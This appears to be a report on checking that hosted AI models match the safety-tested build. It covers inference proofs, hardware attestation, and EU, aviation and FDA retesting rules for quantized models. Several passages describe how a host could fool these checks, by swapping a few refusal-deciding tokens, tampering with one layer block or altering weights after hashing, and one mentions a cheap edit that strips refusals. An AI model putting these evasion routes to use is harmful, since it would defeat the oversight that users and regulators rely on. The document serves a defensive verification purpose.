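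The first proofs for large models were far too slow for normal use. zkLLM, from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would have taken over 18 days.

*Sable* is much faster. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the reply stops. It is 135 MiB, and a single CPU core can check it in 19 seconds.

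The main drawback of *Sable* is that it proves the use of a different version of the model, one converted to integer arithmetic to make results exactly repeatable. On Wikipedia text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Two converted Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and maths, but the reported tests don't include refusals. For safety purposes, the integer version is a new build that needs its own paired test.

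*Sable* also suits only open models, since about 20,000 of its proofs would leak secret weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has proved replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. It too uses an integer version of the model, made from a third party's 4-bit release. Each proof checks one token by default and doesn't cover sampling.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports an even higher speed from a start-up called Attestable, which says it can prove 53 tokens per second of Gemma 4 31B on one H100. As of August 2026, the company hadn't named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't assess its security.

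Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the integer version. The host runs its usual software, which records intermediate results as it goes. Afterwards, a separate program commits to this record and proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation, allowing for normal rounding errors. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ at 0.5 and 105 samples, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It has to be that small because a cheating host could keep trying until it passed by chance, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

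Song's default guarantee starts only at σ = 0.5, so a host could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three groups, and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the default is enough to catch realistic ways of saving money, because a host that rounds all the weights gets nearly every piece of the computation wrong.

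That standard is reasonable for billing but poor for checking refusals. The first few tokens can decide whether a model refuses, and replacing five tokens in a 300-token reply changes less than 2% of it, far below the limit. A replay with Token-DiFR could show large values of δ at those five positions if the verifier looked at individual tokens instead of the average.

The system is also not ready for large models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time in the less strict of Song's two modes, and Song hasn't finished proving that this faster version hides the weights. A proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds, but it made the checked pieces of the weights public.

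### Hardware attestation

With attestation, the customer relies on the chip maker. As the machine starts, a protected part of the processor hashes each piece of software the machine loads and signs the result with a key the maker built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. noze points out that companies already use attestation, unlike proofs. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, gives a server its credentials only after checking its attestation. Google compares the result with "internal reference values", so outsiders still have to rely on Google to choose the right ones.

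Checking the model as well as the software is harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) explains that a CPU usually hashes the weight file before the system copies it to the GPU, so someone who controls the machine could change the weights in between. The paper proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, inside a protected area that includes both the CPU and the GPU. The prototype could do the hashing, but the protected link between Intel's CPUs and a GPU needed TDX Connect, a feature that wasn't yet available.

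A model that spans many GPUs needs this protection on all of them. With tensor parallelism, every GPU contributes to the same sums, so one unprotected GPU could corrupt the whole reply. Each GPU can hash its own part of the weights. If four GPUs have the hashes h₁ to h₄, the system can combine them into one value,

H = hash(hash(h₁, h₂), hash(h₃, h₄)),

and the customer has only one value to compare. If someone replaces the part on the third GPU, the system needs to recompute only the hashes above h₃.

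GPUs often save time by exchanging data directly instead of through the CPU. Spoczynski and Melara note that checks run on the CPU break this direct path. The links between GPUs therefore need their own encryption or authentication, or someone could alter the partial results in transit. The signed record should also state how the operator split the model, since the split can change the outputs.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check a host without protecting every GPU. The host records the activations at the borders between blocks of layers. The customer picks some blocks and has a protected environment recompute just those. If the host quantized the whole model, recomputing any block could reveal it. If the host tampered with only one of 16 blocks, a customer who checks one at random has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the change.

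Attestation has limits even when it works as designed. According to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100's protections. More importantly for safety, attestation shows which code ran but not whether the code is correct. A host whose vLLM software produced faulty prompts for Kimi K2 would have passed, because it was running the software it claimed to run. A replay against a correct reference would have exposed the faulty prompts.

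### Choosing the reference

All these methods compare the host with a reference, but none of them shows that the reference is safe. If a host openly offers a 4-bit build and the verifier uses the same file, every token can match even if the build refuses half as many harmful requests as the original. If the verifier uses the 16-bit original instead, it will flag the 4-bit build even if a refusal test has found no problem with it. The reference therefore has to be the build that passed the safety tests, with the same chat template, cache format and sampling settings. Rebuilding the file to confirm its origin helps, but it doesn't determine those settings.

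The reference also has to include anything outside the model that affected the safety tests. Moonshot's API corrects tool-call IDs and blocks calls to tools that the user didn't offer, and a host with only the weights does neither. Similarly, if a developer tested a model behind a filter that blocks harmful requests, the results don't apply to a host that runs the same weights without the filter.

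A large reference model can be expensive to run. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 1.5 TB, nearly all the memory of eight B200 GPUs, not counting the KV cache. Most customers would have to rely on an auditor.

The auditor can use the same replies to check which model is running and when it refuses. Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat prompts, which wouldn't reveal a host that sends harmful-looking requests to another model. If the auditor instead sends the harmful and harmless prompts from a refusal test, a judge can label the replies, and the auditor can compare their tokens with those from a replay on the tested build.

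## When rules require a changed model to be tested again

Most of these checks are voluntary. The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers repeat their safety tests when a model changes, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

### Whom the EU code covers

According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek aren't on the list. Developers who don't sign have to show compliance another way.

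The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

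These companies always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They also have to look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. These risks are narrower than safety behaviour in general, so the chapter probably wouldn't require a new assessment if a 4-bit build only started refusing more harmless requests.

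### Light checks and full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the chapter sets two levels of testing. At the lighter level, companies run "lighter-touch model evaluations", which can be automated, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Companies choose these points and must justify them in a written framework. The suggested triggers include time, training compute, user access and inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer. They don't include a new weight format or type of chip, but a company could add either.

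A full assessment must meet much stricter standards. The chapter suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks, and it normally requires outside evaluators. A company must complete a full assessment before it releases a model, and another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". One example of such grounds in Measure 7.6 is that the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as bias or unreliability, and affordances include the tools and computing power it can use.

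If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers a new assessment, it has to finish that assessment before it releases the change. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. For its most capable models, it also has to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

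The two levels depend on each other. A company that never tests its 4-bit build may have no reason to think anything has changed, so the duty to do a full assessment may never arise. The choice of trigger points therefore matters a great deal. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticises how much discretion companies have over their evaluations, which focus on standard public releases and cover other settings less consistently.

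### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A company can do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. It then doesn't need outside evaluators, six-monthly reports or a public summary. The model has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model's scores on short capability benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
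- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

The benchmark condition is a poor check on a compressed model because it measures what the model can do. A build that has become slightly less capable but much less likely to refuse would pass. Only the third condition could catch the lost refusals, and it depends largely on what the company knows, although the chapter tells companies to leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty. Published tests have found builds that kept their quality but lost many refusals, so a company that hasn't tested for this can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

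### Three changes by the developer

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's own 4-bit build is therefore a version of the original model, not a new one. It still isn't exempt from testing, because the chapter's definition of a model includes versions that are "used widely". If most users will get the 4-bit build from the first day, the assessment before release should cover it.

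If the developer switches to 4 bits later, it needs a new assessment only if the change is material. The chapter counts training a model to refuse certain requests as a safety measure, so a large drop in refusals of weapons questions should qualify as material. A shift of one percentage point on ordinary harmful requests probably wouldn't.

The Commission names distillation and quantization among the techniques that make it hard to tell whether a model is new or a version of an existing one. If a distilled model counts as part of its teacher model's lifecycle, releasing it would very likely be a material change, because it has different weights and often refuses different requests. The full assessment would then have to come before the release.

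But a student that started from a separately trained small model has its own main training run, so it might count as a separate model. The Commission estimates training compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. A student with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The developer must also count the compute used to generate any non-public training text with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student could therefore fall outside the safety chapter even if its teacher is covered, unless the Commission designates the student as a systemic risk.

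**New hardware.** The chapter treats rapid inference and running many copies in parallel as possible sources of risk, so moving to chips that let a model think ten times as long per request could require a new assessment. A switch to different chips of the same speed would not normally require one, although two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 affected only certain chips. A developer could cover this case by running a light evaluation for every new chip type.

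If a hardware fault materially changed the model's behaviour, the developer would have to update its report within a reasonable time of finding out. The rule about finishing the assessment first wouldn't help, because nobody would have expected the change.

### When someone else changes the model

Many 4-bit files come from third parties. Under the guidelines, a third party takes on a provider's legal duties only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The law firm Orrick (2025), in *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, notes that this test applies only to third parties, not the original developer.

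The table shows the test applied to the same model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The GPTQ row shows the result if calibration uses 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each.

| Modification | Compute in FLOP | Share of the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest value | almost none | almost zero |
| GPTQ | under 10¹⁷ | less than a millionth |
| Training on 1 billion tokens of a teacher's text | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 15,000 |
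| Training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | one third |

Ordinary quantization uses far less compute than the limit. This is true even if the third party doesn't know how much compute the original took, because the fallback limit is at least 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A host that only compresses the KV cache doesn't modify the weights.

Compute is also a poor measure of lost safety. Arditi and colleagues' edit removes most of a model's refusals using almost no compute, so it too would fall far below the limit. The European Commission could still argue that such an edit significantly changes the systemic risk, because the compute test is only indicative. But under the narrower description in its *General FAQ*, third parties become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute limit.

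Some responsibility may remain with the original developer. Under the safety chapter, companies should consider how they release a model, what software others may build it into, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A company that publishes the weights of a covered model can foresee that people will round them to 4 bits, so its assessment should arguably include a few common 4-bit formats. The chapter doesn't apply to open models below the systemic-risk threshold, and a third party's 4-bit version of one can reach users without anyone being required to test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

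### What is in force in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, this year's amendments to the Act did not delay these duties but postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028.

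The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

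The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that they made these choices. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to develop the capacity to check companies' claims, including their evaluation results. For compressed models, that would mean testing the build that users get, which the Commission's power to run its own evaluations appears to allow.

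### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation has a more direct answer to the question of which version to test. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version that actually runs. A company seeking approval has to do roughly the following:

1. Test the trained model in the environment where it was developed.
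2. Identify every later conversion or optimisation, such as quantization or pruning, along with the software and hardware used for it, and check how it affects the model's behaviour.
3. Test the resulting inference model, including on the hardware it will run on.

Under this approach, a good result for the 16-bit model could never replace a test of the 4-bit model. Moving to a new processor would also require new evidence.

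In aviation, control means recording the exact version of every part and approving each change. Validation means checking that the requirements are right, and verification means checking that the product meets them, so a refusal test on a 4-bit build would be verification. For medical devices, validation means showing that the finished device meets the needs of its intended use.

Aviation's method works best when the company can define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as daylight for a model that recognises runways. A chat model accepts any text, so even a thorough test of the running version covers a much smaller share of the inputs it may receive.

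The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers plan for changes. Its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices describes a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

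For example, the maker of a device that detects tumours might plan to convert its model from 16 to 8 bits. The plan could require the 8-bit version to find at least 99% of the tumours that the 16-bit version finds in a fixed set of scans. If it found 98%, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

An AI developer could do the same for its next 4-bit build by deciding in advance which prompts to use, how large a drop in refusals to accept and how to respond to a failed test. This plan could go in the descriptions the EU code already requires of companies, which cover their trigger points and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. The main difference is that the FDA can reject a plan with too generous a margin, while under the EU code the company approves its own framework and then sends it to the AI Office.

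### What developers disclose about the tested version

In their reports to the AI Office, companies that follow the EU code have to describe the model versions they release or use and explain how risks, safeguards and test scores compare across them. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders usually rely on system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

In its December 2024 system card for the o1 model, OpenAI stated which tests it had run on a nearly finished version and which on the released one. It judged that the earlier results still applied because the later training had made only small improvements. Readers can therefore see which stage of training the tests covered, but two copies from the same stage can still differ in weight format, cache format or serving software.

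Those details belong in a system card too, because Anthropic's 2025 faults and OpenAI's replayed conversations showed that a model's behaviour can change with the system around it. Neither case shows that a company knowingly tested one build and served another.

### Whether to test every build

One reason to test every build is that the same kind of rounding can make one model refuse more often and another less often, so results from one build are a weak guide to the next. Testing is also inexpensive for a company that serves millions of users, since a basic paired test needs only a few hundred to a few thousand prompts.

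The case against retesting after every change grows stronger as the number of configurations increases. Suppose a company uses three types of chip, two weight formats and two cache formats, and updates its software every month. Testing all 12 configurations after each update would take 144 tests a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about seven of these would raise a false alarm even if the model's safety behaviour had not changed. If each test were a full assessment of 20 business days, one team would need over 11 years to test one year's updates. Repeat assessments would be faster because the tests already exist, but the burden would still be very large.

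Much of that work would also reveal little. Rounding is unlikely to give a model new knowledge of how to make a weapon, so the original's capability results will usually be a reasonable upper limit for a 4-bit build. A refusal test may also matter less if the company relies mainly on a separate, unchanged filter to block dangerous requests.

These objections are good reasons not to repeat every expert evaluation, but they don't justify skipping a short paired test of each new build, chip type or cache format. For a company under the EU code, the prompts should include requests about weapons and cyberattacks, because the model's responses to these could change even if its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests stays stable. Routine software updates could get a smaller automated check. A clear shift in the results of any of these tests would be a reason for a full assessment, but a newly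 distilled model should get one from the start.
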